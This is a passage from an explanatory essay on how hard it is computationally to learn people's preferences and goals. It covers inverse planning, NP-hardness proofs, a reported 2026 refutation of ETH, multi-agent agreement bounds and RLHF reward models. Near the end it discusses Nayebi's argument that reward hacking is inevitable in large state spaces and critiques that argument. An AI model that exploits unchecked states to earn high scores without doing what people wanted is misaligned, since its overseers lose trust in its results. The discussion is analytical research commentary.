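The entries for the networks count yes-or-no statements, while the others count numbers that may need several digits each. The learner also has to learn which features are parents of which. Even so, with 20 features the structured models are thousands of times smaller than the arbitrary one. The networks lose this advantage if the number of parents is unlimited, because their VC dimension, measured on pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature, is then 2^n − 1, the same as for arbitrary rankings.

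*On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) describes a model that falls between additive and arbitrary preferences. It calculates the value of a bundle by adding the values of its parts, taking the largest, or adding them only if every part is present. For example, a holiday in Hawaii requires both a flight and a hotel, and someone who wants only one trip values a set of trips as much as the best one in it. If each item appears only once in the formula, the number of questions needed to learn the preferences grows only with the square of the number of items. A learner can tell which operation applies by asking about items together. If a flight to Hawaii is worth $400, a flight to the Bahamas on the same day is worth $300, and the two together are worth $400, the person wants only the better one.

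### When the structure is wrong

All of these reductions come from excluding most possible preferences. If the person's real preferences are among those excluded, the learner cannot infer them, however much data it has.

Blum and colleagues mention a left shoe and a right shoe, which are worth little separately but a reasonable amount together. Suppose a pair is worth $50 and a single shoe nothing. An additive model has to give each shoe a fixed value and add the two to value a pair. If the learner sees the buyer's values for no shoes, the left shoe, the right shoe and the pair equally often, valuing each shoe at $16.67 minimises the squared error. An assistant using this model would pay $10 for a worthless single shoe and turn down a pair worth $50 when it is offered for $40. Even a million observations in these proportions would give the same estimate of $16.67.

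A conditional preference network may show that someone prefers a lighter laptop to a heavier one and a bigger screen to a smaller one, other things being equal, but not whether they would accept a smaller screen to get a lighter laptop. Alanazi and colleagues point out that people also find such comparisons harder to answer. Choosing for someone mostly involves trade-offs like this, so an assistant would need more information for the decisions where its help is most useful. Some comparisons follow from a chain of statements in the network, but finding the chain can take impractically long.

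The model with three operations fails if an item has two uses, such as a flight that could be part of either of two trips. Zinkevich and colleagues note that even allowing each item to appear twice in the formula can make the number of questions exponential.

An observer can test for some of these failures. Offering the buyer a pair of shoes quickly shows that the additive model is wrong. But the number of possible tests also grows explosively. Twenty features can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 184,756 groups of ten. A traveller might not mind a late flight, a hotel whose reception closes at midnight or an airport without taxis. Any two of these are fine together, but all three would leave the traveller outside the hotel overnight. A model with the right value for every feature and every pair of features would still recommend a holiday with all three.

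## How much computation does it take to work out someone's goals?

An observer may know how a person plans and have seen enough of their behaviour to determine their goals. The observer must still work out what those goals are, as with a sudoku that has all the clues it needs. This is quick if the person pursues one goal at a time, but can be extremely slow if they pursue many at once.

### Planning in reverse

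Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat goal inference as planning run backwards. The observer starts with a map of where the person could be, which moves are possible and what each move costs. In the paper's mazes, a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2 until the person reaches the goal. For each possible goal, the observer works out the cost of the best route from every square. The noisy-rationality formula turns these costs into probabilities, so that the person usually takes a good route but sometimes doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

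P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose Ben is walking to either the bakery or the library, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. A wall with a gap in it stands in his way. The bakery is 6 steps away through the gap and 8 around the wall, while the library is 9 steps away through the gap and 8 around the wall. With β = 1, Ben goes around the wall 12% of the time if he wants the bakery and 73% of the time if he wants the library. So if he goes around, the probability that he wants the library rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If the wall had no gap, he would have to go around in either case, and the probability would stay at 50%.

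People reason in much the same way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal the gap led to.

The result also depends on what kinds of goal the observer considers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back. Their first model allows only one fixed goal, so it treats her turn as an error. The second allows her to change her mind, and the third allows her to have an errand on the way, such as posting a letter. The change-of-mind model matched participants' guesses best in two of the three experiments. The errand model did best in the other, where participants saw several paths from different starting points pass through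 the same place.

This is good evidence about how people guess, but not about how often they guess correctly, because the dots had no goals beyond the ones the researchers gave them. The mazes were also small enough for a computer to try every goal.

### One goal at a time

Even one change of mind seems to make the calculation much longer. If Ben could have any of three goals at each of 20 steps, there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible sequences of goals.

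The observer doesn't need to check them all, because Ben's goal at each step depends only on his goal at the previous one. After each step, the observer can keep just the most probable sequence ending in each of the three goals and discard the rest. Extending these to the next step takes nine comparisons, three for each new goal. The calculation takes 171 comparisons instead of billions, and watching Ben for twice as long roughly doubles the work.

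Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that all three of Baker and colleagues' models are tractable in this way, in the supplementary material for *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. Their proof uses a measure called *treewidth*, which is found by dividing all the variables in a model, such as Ben's position, action and goal at each step, into overlapping groups. Variables that directly affect one another must share a group, and the groups must connect in a tree, without loops. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group when the variables are divided to make that group as small as possible.

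The amount of computation grows exponentially with treewidth but only modestly with the number of groups. In the three models, the groups contain four, five and six variables, so treewidth never exceeds 6, however long the observer watches. If each variable has two possible values, a group of six has 64 combinations, and the observer must consider about 64,000 over 1,000 steps.

These results assume that each variable has a limited number of values and that the observer already has a table of how likely each action is under each goal. Filling in the table requires planning for every goal, which is easy in a small maze where the person can see everything. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan becomes intractable in general if the person can see only part of their surroundings. Filling in the table could then take too long, even before the observer starts to infer the person's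 goal.

### Several goals at once

Suppose Ana is giving a dinner and may have any combination of five goals: to save money, to impress her guests, to eat outdoors, to avoid washing up and to use her grandmother's china. The observer knows two rules about how she plans:

- She serves soup if she wants to save money, or doesn't want to impress her guests, or doesn't want to eat outdoors.
- She uses paper plates if she wants to eat outdoors, or wants to avoid washing up, or doesn't want to use the china.

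She serves soup on paper plates. Writing G₁ to G₅ for the five goals in order, the observer has to find a combination that satisfies

(G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅).

Twenty-four of the 32 combinations fit. This is a tiny example of *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition can be met in at most three ways. Blokpoel and colleagues use this formula to illustrate their proof that inferring many simultaneous goals is NP-hard.

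The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a problem about someone's goals. Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks. Each condition becomes an action that the person takes exactly when the condition holds. Another variable records whether the person has taken every action so far. The observer learns that the person took every action and has to find the most probable combination of goals.

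If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, the combination of goals in that solution makes the observed behaviour certain, while any combination that breaks a condition makes the behaviour impossible. The most probable combination must therefore be a solution. If the problem has no solution, any answer will break at least one condition, and checking for this takes very little time.

So a fast method for inferring goals would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be quickly translated into 3-SAT, so the method would solve all of those quickly too. Problems with this property are called NP-hard, and no fast method for them exists unless P equals NP.

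More data would not remove the difficulty. If Ana had 100 possible goals, observing several hundred actions might leave only one combination of goals that fits, but the observer would still have to find it among 2^100 (about 10^30) possible combinations.

### What shortens the search?

A problem can be NP-hard in general but quick to solve whenever some part of it is small. It is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a number k, such as the size of that part, if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the whole problem, c is a constant and f is any computable function, even an exponential one. For example, if n is a million, a method that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a billion steps when k is 10, but about 10^36 when k is 100, which is far too many to run.

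Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise what researchers have proved about this for goal inference.

| What is small | Fast method for every case? |
|---|---|
| Number of observed actions, options per action, number of goals | No |
| Number of observed actions, options per action, values per goal | No |
| Number of goals, values per goal | Yes |
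| Values per goal, and one explanation is highly probable | Yes |

"No" here assumes that P and NP differ.

Inferring someone's goals can be hard even from a single observation, because one action can depend on all of their goals and so encode an entire 3-SAT problem. The rule for that action has to be written as a formula, since a complete table would be enormous. A longer record doesn't necessarily make the problem easier, because the extra actions may have nothing to do with the person's goals. Limiting each variable to two values doesn't make it easy either, since the dinner example uses only two.

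Having few goals helps only if each goal has few possible values. With three goals and ten possible values each, the observer can check all 1,000 combinations. But "have a good holiday" could count as one goal with 2^100 possible values, one for each kind of holiday. It would then be as hard to infer as 100 separate yes-or-no goals.

The last row of the table is easy to misread because a combination of goals can be certain once the observer has seen Ana's behaviour and still be hard to find. If only one of the 2^100 combinations fits what she did, finding it may be as hard as any 3-SAT problem. The search is easier if the combination and the behaviour were probable together before the observer saw anything. Suppose the right combination of 100 goals had at least a 10% chance in advance, and Ana's goals don't depend on one another. The observer can consider one goal at a time and drop any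 partial combination whose chance falls below 10%. At most ten can remain at each stage, because their chances can't add up to more than 100%. This method works well when people want what they usually want, but not when their goals are surprising.

Zeppi and Blokpoel use these results to test the idea that culture makes people easier to understand. Habits and rituals might limit how many goals people pursue at once, and shared norms might make it clearer what an action is for. But in every case where the problem is known to be tractable, each goal must also have few possible values, and they found no cultural process that would guarantee this. Even if people shared all of their possible goals, there might still be far too many to search.

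#### Following a few guesses

An observer who can't check every combination of goal and plan can keep a sample of promising ones. Sequential inverse plan search, which Zhi-Xuan and other researchers introduced in 2020, follows a limited number of guesses about a person's goal and plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action well and replaces the worst ones with copies of the better ones. It also assumes that people plan only part of the way ahead and then plan again, so it can extend a partial plan for each guess instead of finding the best complete plan for every possible goal. With this assumption, it can recognise what someone was trying to do even if their plan failed.

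The method saves the most work when a few goals explain nearly everything the person does. It can fail when good guesses are rare. Suppose an observer starts with 1,000 random combinations of Ana's 100 goals, and each of her actions rules out one combination in eight, as the soup did. After 100 independent actions, the chance that any of the original 1,000 still fits is about one in 600. Copying the survivors wouldn't help, because the right combination was probably not in the original 1,000. The observer would need a good way to propose new guesses.

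### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that training a system on examples of what people do, without trying to infer their goals, is also intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method anyone could invent.

Their problem, *AI-by-Learning*, gives the engineer a size limit K and a source of examples, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

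Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some constant d. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition.

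This sounds very easy. If Ana chooses among four desserts, random guessing is right 25% of the time. With n = 1,000 and both δ and ε set to 1/n, the engineer only has to produce a program that is right 25.1% of the time, and only has to succeed in one attempt out of 1,000.

#### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The examples now consist of n bits followed by a single bit to predict, and someone guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the last bit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it with a probability above

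1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)),

where δ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the advantage over tossing a coin is at most 1/2^100. The task is to say which of the two is true. It seems as though it should be easy to distinguish perfect prediction from almost none, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could run it many times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test each resulting program on fresh examples. At least one run will almost certainly produce a program noticeably better than chance if a perfect program exists, and no run can if none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

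Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates substantially from human behaviour, however impressive it looks. They also conclude that claims that human-level AI will inevitably arrive soon must be false.

#### The objection

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples in the proof need not come from people. The proof runs a method for learning human behaviour on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and a method could work well on human behaviour but fail on these examples. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that must work on every source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, and human behaviour is at most one such source.

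A learner that considers average brightness can easily sort photographs into light and dark, but the same argument would imply that no computer can learn to do this. The mathematics doesn't change when the labels "average brightness below 128" and "above 128" replace human behaviour. Guerzhoy makes the same point about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago.

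Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their examples aren't completely arbitrary, since an efficient process must generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement rules out too little, because an efficient process can produce nonsense that no person would write, or apply a cryptographic function that nobody could learn from its outputs.

A better defence might be that people can compute such functions. Van Rooij and colleagues say that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as any other function. For example, Ana could choose her dessert every evening by encrypting the date with a secret key. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and notes that if they write down the steps, a learner could use those too. If the key is deliberately left out of the data, we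 learn nothing interesting about human behaviour from failing to predict Ana's dessert.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim about human-like AI. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. It also doesn't affect the theorem about arbitrary examples, which matters to anyone who hopes to rely on a simplicity prior. In Perfect-vs-Chance, it isn't feasible to find out whether there is a pattern, even if any pattern is guaranteed to have a short, fast program. A learner needs some further bias that suits the people it is learning from, and trained models may well have one.

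### What changed in October 2026?

If P and NP differ, no method can solve an NP-hard problem in time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, but the time might still grow more slowly than exponentially. For a problem with n variables, n^(log₂ n) and 2^n steps both grow faster than any fixed power of n. With 100 variables, the first is about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a fast computer can manage, and the second is about 10^30.

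Researchers used to fill this gap with the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that, for some constant c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Blokpoel and colleagues' proof creates one goal for each variable, so under this hypothesis the worst-case time needed to infer someone's goals would grow exponentially with the number of goals.

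The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026. Anthropic released another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier with no human input. Both companies' models also produced proofs that a computer can check. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's method takes about

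2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's size. The O hides a constant. If that constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000. The exponent per variable falls towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly.

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has no practical effect on the search for someone's goals. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on every problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, OpenAI's method is just an exhaustive search. By comparison, the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

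The refutation does change what researchers can claim. Zeppi and Blokpoel describe intractable theories of the mind as needing exponential time or worse, and illustrate this with a problem of size 100 that would take 4 × 10^17 years. An NP-hardness proof never justified that claim on its own, and researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to fill the gap. Fortnow points out that results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Inferring many goals may take exponential time, but a translation from 3-SAT is no longer a reason to think so.

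The new method doesn't change which problems are NP-hard or settle whether P equals NP. It also doesn't extend to every NP problem, because translating a problem such as finding the shortest tour of n cities into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the method no longer saves computation. The method can find a combination of goals that fits Ana's actions if each action depends with certainty on at most three yes-or-no goals. But if she sometimes acts at random, or some goals are more probable than others, the task is to find the most probable combination, which is a different problem.

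In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the original hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. If this held with c = 1/2, a problem with 10,000 variables could still take around 2^100 steps. But people believed the original hypothesis largely because many had tried and failed to find a faster method, and that reason is much less convincing now. People believe that P and NP differ partly because of similar failures. Gasarch finds another reason more persuasive, that a fast method for 3-SAT would make every NP problem easy.

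### The worst case and the usual case

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and most cases may be much easier. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues' argument to calling one particular SAT problem difficult because SAT is NP-hard in general. If each condition in that problem involves only two variables, a computer can solve it quickly.

Suppose Ana serves soup if she wants to save money or doesn't want to impress her guests, and otherwise doesn't. If an observer sees her serve soup and guesses that she wants to impress her guests, the observer can conclude that she also wants to save money. That conclusion may settle another goal, and so on, until every affected condition holds or the observer reaches a contradiction that rules out the guess. With three goals in each condition, a guess about one can leave two others that could each explain her choice, and the number of cases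 to check can multiply.

Practical programs for solving SAT problems use this kind of structure. The standard approach, *conflict-driven clause learning*, makes guesses and follows their consequences. When some combination of guesses leads to a contradiction, it records that combination and never tries it again. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method that refuted the hypothesis will ever beat this approach in practice.

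The structure of people's goals may also make the search smaller. If Ana's 100 yes-or-no goals fall into 20 groups of five, and goals in different groups never affect the same action, the observer can check each group's 32 combinations separately. That takes 20 × 32 = 640 checks instead of 2^100. The groups can overlap a little, as long as the treewidth stays small. But if every decision about dinner also depends on her work, her health and her sister's feelings, the groups merge and the search grows again.

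People understand one another quickly, which suggests that everyday cases are usually easy or that people settle for rough answers. It is hard to tell which, because experiments such as Baker and colleagues' use only a few possible goals. Everyday cases are also a poor guide to people with a reason to hide what they want, such as negotiators, who may deliberately act in ways that are hard to interpret.

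An observer using an approximate method may not notice when a case is hard. It can quickly check whether a combination of goals fits everything Ana did, but checking that no other combination is more probable can be as hard as the original search.

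## How does the cost grow with more people and more objectives?

Learning what 1,000 people want takes at most 1,000 times as much work as learning what one person wants, because an assistant can learn about each person separately. The work grows much faster as outcomes gain features.

Suppose an assistant books holidays that differ in 20 yes-or-no features. The table shows how many numbers it must learn to know what every possible holiday is worth to everyone it serves.

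| Preferences | One person | 1,000 people with the same tastes | 1,000 people with unrelated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a fixed value | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Arbitrary | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | about 1 billion |

The rows differ because the assistant doesn't know what any one person wants, and the last two columns differ because people want different things. If everyone has the same tastes, adding people helps, because the assistant can divide its questions among them. Most populations probably fall between the last two columns. For example, if the 1,000 people belong to ten types and each feature has a fixed value, the assistant needs 200 numbers, plus about 3.3 bits per person to record each person's type.

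In Nisan and Segal's inheritance problem, too, the cost came from the number of objects, not the number of sisters.

### When a group needs one answer

Things get harder if the group has to share one holiday. Suppose Ana's order of preference is beach, mountains, city. Her sister's is mountains, city, beach, and their mother's is city, beach, mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to a city, and two prefer a city to the beach. No ranking matches all three majorities, even though each person is consistent and the assistant knows exactly what everyone wants.

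Developers of language models face this problem when they fit one reward function to many people's comparisons of answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) describes the task as converting differing judgements into a single scalar reward.

When users have different preferences, the resulting compromise can leave their average satisfaction short of the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with β, the reliability of their choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces this exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gave before this training. In a representative case, the loss grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers can therefore reduce the loss by collecting comparisons of the kind of answers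 their model gives.

### How much must a group communicate to agree?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies a group of N agents, some human and some AI, with M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information about the true state. They exchange messages until, for each objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, their expected scores must be within 0.01 of each other more than 95% of the time.

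All the agents use the same scoring functions, so they disagree only about facts. Suppose Ana expects a hotel to score 0.8, and her sister, who has heard about building work next door, expects 0.5. They can settle this by talking. But if Ana doesn't mind noise and her sister hates it, the framework needs two objectives, the hotel's value to Ana and its value to her sister. They can then agree on both numbers and still want different hotels. If every person needs a separate set of objectives, M grows with N.

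#### The lower bound

Nayebi's main result is that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives a proof. Each person has a private number, which we can take to be between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and the score is half the sum of these numbers. Suppose there are only two people, Ana and her sister, that ε = 0.01, and that Ana already knows her sister's number. To get the score right to within 0.01, her sister must guess Ana's number to within 0.02, so each guess covers at most 4% of the possibilities. If Ana sends t bits, her sister can receive at most 2^t different messages and make one guess for each. Four bits allow 16 guesses, which cover at most 64% of the possibilities, so Ana must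 send at least five bits for her sister to succeed 95% of the time.

A faster computer wouldn't help Ana's sister, because she can't calculate a number that only Ana knows. Halving ε adds one bit, which is where log(1/ε) comes from. Each new objective adds new private numbers, which explains the factor M.

The factor N² is doubtful. The 2025 proof adds up the cost for every pair of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, so at five bits each they would need 225 bits. But if each person announces six bits of their number to everyone, the total is only 60 bits. Everyone then knows everyone else's number to within 1/128. Any two people have the same estimates for the other eight, so their expected scores differ by less than 0.01. Adding up the pairs overcounts because each announcement informs nine people at once. The cost in this example grows in proportion to N, so a different example would be needed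 to show that the worst case requires N².

For any ordinary number of objectives, the formula doesn't support Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. For 1,000 people, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, even the version with N² gives about 6.6 billion bits, ignoring constant factors. That is 0.8 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The number of bits becomes exponential only if the number of objectives is itself exponential. Nayebi's example, repeated in a talk in June 2026, is a separate objective for every state. Values like that would resemble the dessert ranking with no pattern, and human values are almost certainly more regular.

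#### The upper bound

Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, after at most on the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

messages, where D is the number of states in the largest task.

The two terms correspond to two stages. In the first, the agents exchange their current estimates until their beliefs could all have come from the same starting probabilities. Each agent starts with groups of states that it cannot tell apart. As long as the agents disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and split one of its groups. There can be at most about N × D splits, and each may take about N messages, so this stage may take about N²D messages for each objective.

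The second stage uses Scott Aaronson's 2005 result that two agents with the same starting probabilities can reach approximate agreement after a number of messages that depends on ε and δ but not on D. Nayebi extends this to every pair of agents and every objective at once. This requires a much smaller chance of failure for each pair and objective, which produces most of the large powers of N and M.

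The table shows the effect of doubling each quantity, with ε and δ both 0.1 and constant factors ignored. The number of states is 2 to the power of the number of yes-or-no features.

| Case | Lower bound, in bits | First stage, in messages | Second stage, in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objectives, 10 agents, 20 features | 3,300 | 1 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^14 |
| 20 objectives | 6,600 | 2 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^14 |
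| 20 agents | 13,300 | 4 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^16 |
| 40 features | 3,300 | 1 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^14 |

Doubling the number of agents makes the second stage 128 times as long, while doubling the number of features makes the first stage about a million times as long. Nayebi proves that the procedure works just as well if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low", so the units in the table are roughly comparable. The procedure might therefore use more than ten billion times as much communication as the agents are known to need.

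The general lower bound doesn't depend on D. Nayebi's proof that the cost must grow with D covers only a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first build a shared set of starting probabilities in a particular way and no single bit can change any agent's beliefs much. Other methods may avoid this growth.

#### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't calculate one another's expectations exactly, so Nayebi also considers agents who estimate them from random samples and send noisy messages. These agents still reach agreement, but the limit on how long this takes is now exponential, with N²D in the exponent of one term and M²N⁷ in the exponent of another.

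Nayebi's example has two agents with one objective and the same starting probabilities. Both ε and δ are 1/2, so the agents barely have to agree, but their conversation must look roughly like one between perfect reasoners. The limit on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. People manage to agree on everyday decisions, so the size of this limit probably reflects the procedure more than the difficulty of agreeing.

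Nayebi also proves an exponential lower bound for procedures that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a rare event with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. The bound is exponential because Nayebi sets ν at about e^−D, so the agents need about e^D samples. If there were 1,000 equally likely states, any particular one would turn up after about 1,000 samples on average, but an event with probability e^−1000 would never turn up in practice.

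Nayebi takes this as evidence that *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake about an event with probability e^−D changes the expected score by at most e^−D. Such a mistake matters only if a system makes the event much more likely by seeking it out, as Yudkowsky's wish-granting device does in the burning building. The theorem shows that sampling leaves rare states unchecked, but whether a system will exploit them depends on how it searches.

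### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a stronger claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's judgements. They argue that no such system can have all three of these properties:

- It is representative, meaning that it matches the values of a diverse population to within ε.
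- It is tractable, meaning that the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- It is robust, meaning that attacks and unfamiliar conditions cause it to fail with a probability of at most δ.

For a global population, with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001, they say a system needs at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. They estimate the total to be between 10^16 and 10^51 operations, which corresponds to between 53 and 170 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

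#### Where does the exponential come from?

If each dimension is a yes-or-no feature, 2^d is the number of possible contexts. A learner has to learn the preferences for all 2^d contexts separately if nothing it learns in one applies to any other. If contexts share structure, it may need to learn far less, such as 53 numbers for 53 features that each have a fixed value.

So the exponential growth is best read as a result of assuming that contexts share no structure. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this. They call their arguments "complexity sketches", say that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty in particular settings, and list reducing the dependence on d as a research goal. Robustness could be hard to achieve even when preferences are simple, since finding the one combination of features that makes a system fail may take a long search. But that would need a separate argument,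 which would apply equally to a system that served only Ana.

#### How much data do companies collect?

Sahoo and colleagues say that current systems learn from 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while representing the whole world would take 10 million to 100 million. The first figure is too low for some well-known systems. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which makes at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023, about a seventh of the 10 million that Sahoo and colleagues call for. By their figures, current systems use at most a thousandth of that amount.

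The second figure depends on the number of groups and contexts that need their own estimate, not on the size of the world's population. To estimate what share of people prefer one answer to another, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, a pollster needs about 9,600 randomly chosen people, whether they come from a large city or the whole world. Ten million responses would be enough for about 1,000 such estimates.

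Their criticism of who provides the data is much stronger. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. We would learn a lot about their preferences from another million of their comparisons, but very little about anyone else's.

### Which of these costs can designers avoid?

Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer objectives, which reduces M. Cutting 1,000 objectives to five would divide the lower bound by 200 and the second stage of the procedure by 8 million. Nayebi's diagram of the framework shows five objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy.

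Putting many objectives under one name, such as "helpfulness", doesn't reduce the work much, though, because the function that scores it may be as complicated as the 1,000 objectives it replaced. Leaving objectives out does reduce it. Nayebi suggests *corrigibility*, roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off, as a small set of values that many people could accept. Ana's family might all agree to that, but the assistant couldn't use it to choose their holiday destination.

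Restricting the contexts in which a system works reduces both D and the d in the trilemma. Each yes-or-no feature that designers remove halves the number of states. For example, an assistant that only books trains doesn't need to learn whether people like sea views. A smaller D shortens the first stage of Nayebi's procedure but doesn't change the general lower bound, which doesn't contain D.

For systems that can't be restricted like this, Nayebi suggests concentrating checks on the states that matter most for safety. That seems sensible, but the designer has to know which states those are, and could easily miss a combination like the one that left the traveller outside the hotel.

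Sahoo and colleagues also suggest asking people questions mainly where they disagree. Suppose ten people have the same preferences in 99% of a million contexts. Asking everyone about every context takes 10 million answers. Asking one person about every context, and the other nine only about the 10,000 where they differ, takes 1.09 million. In Nayebi's upper bound, this is roughly like having a smaller D for everyone after the first person. Each added person then has to give far fewer answers, but the first person still has to give a million.

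The assistant also has to predict where people will disagree before it asks them, because if it picks contexts at random, 99 out of 100 will reveal no difference. It may also be unable to resolve the disagreements it finds. Once it knows that Ana wants the beach, her sister the mountains and their mother a city, asking again won't settle which holiday to book.

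## How do present AI systems learn preferences despite these limits?

If Ana tells a language model that she had cake again last night and wishes she hadn't, it will probably suggest ways to resist cake rather than a better bakery, even though it has never seen her choose a dessert. Present systems learn what people want mostly from ordinary text and from people's judgements of the systems' answers.

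### Learning from what people write

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The text is full of people saying what they want, making excuses and regretting mistakes. After "I was exhausted, so I gave in and had the", "cake" is a better prediction than "salad". To predict well in many such cases, a model has to learn when people call a choice a lapse. It can therefore learn many normative assumptions that nobody could write out in full.

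*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice could mean that the student likes small classes or that the student prefers names near the start of the alphabet, but people would guess the first. To use this kind of common sense, the researchers asked a language model why someone might choose each of two options, and condensed its answers into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. They then inferred each participant's preferences from about 20 choices, using these ten dimensions instead of the 4,096 numbers that represented each option. Compared with using ten random dimensions, this improved predictions of the participant's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

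Random dimensions are easy to beat, so the researchers also tried the ten dimensions that capture the most variation between the options, which are chosen without any knowledge of human reasons. The language model's dimensions did better on moral dilemmas but only about as well on films.

A model that learns people's assumptions about one another will also learn the wrong ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. But when GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from a choice, its answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also overestimate how rational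 other people are. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may predict gambles better.

### Learning from comparisons

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on example answers and then collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A *reward model*, normally another neural network, learns to give each answer a number. As Sahoo and colleagues set out, its training minimises

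L = −Σ log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where a is the answer the rater chose, b is the one they rejected, r is the reward, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is the *Bradley-Terry* loss, named after two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952.

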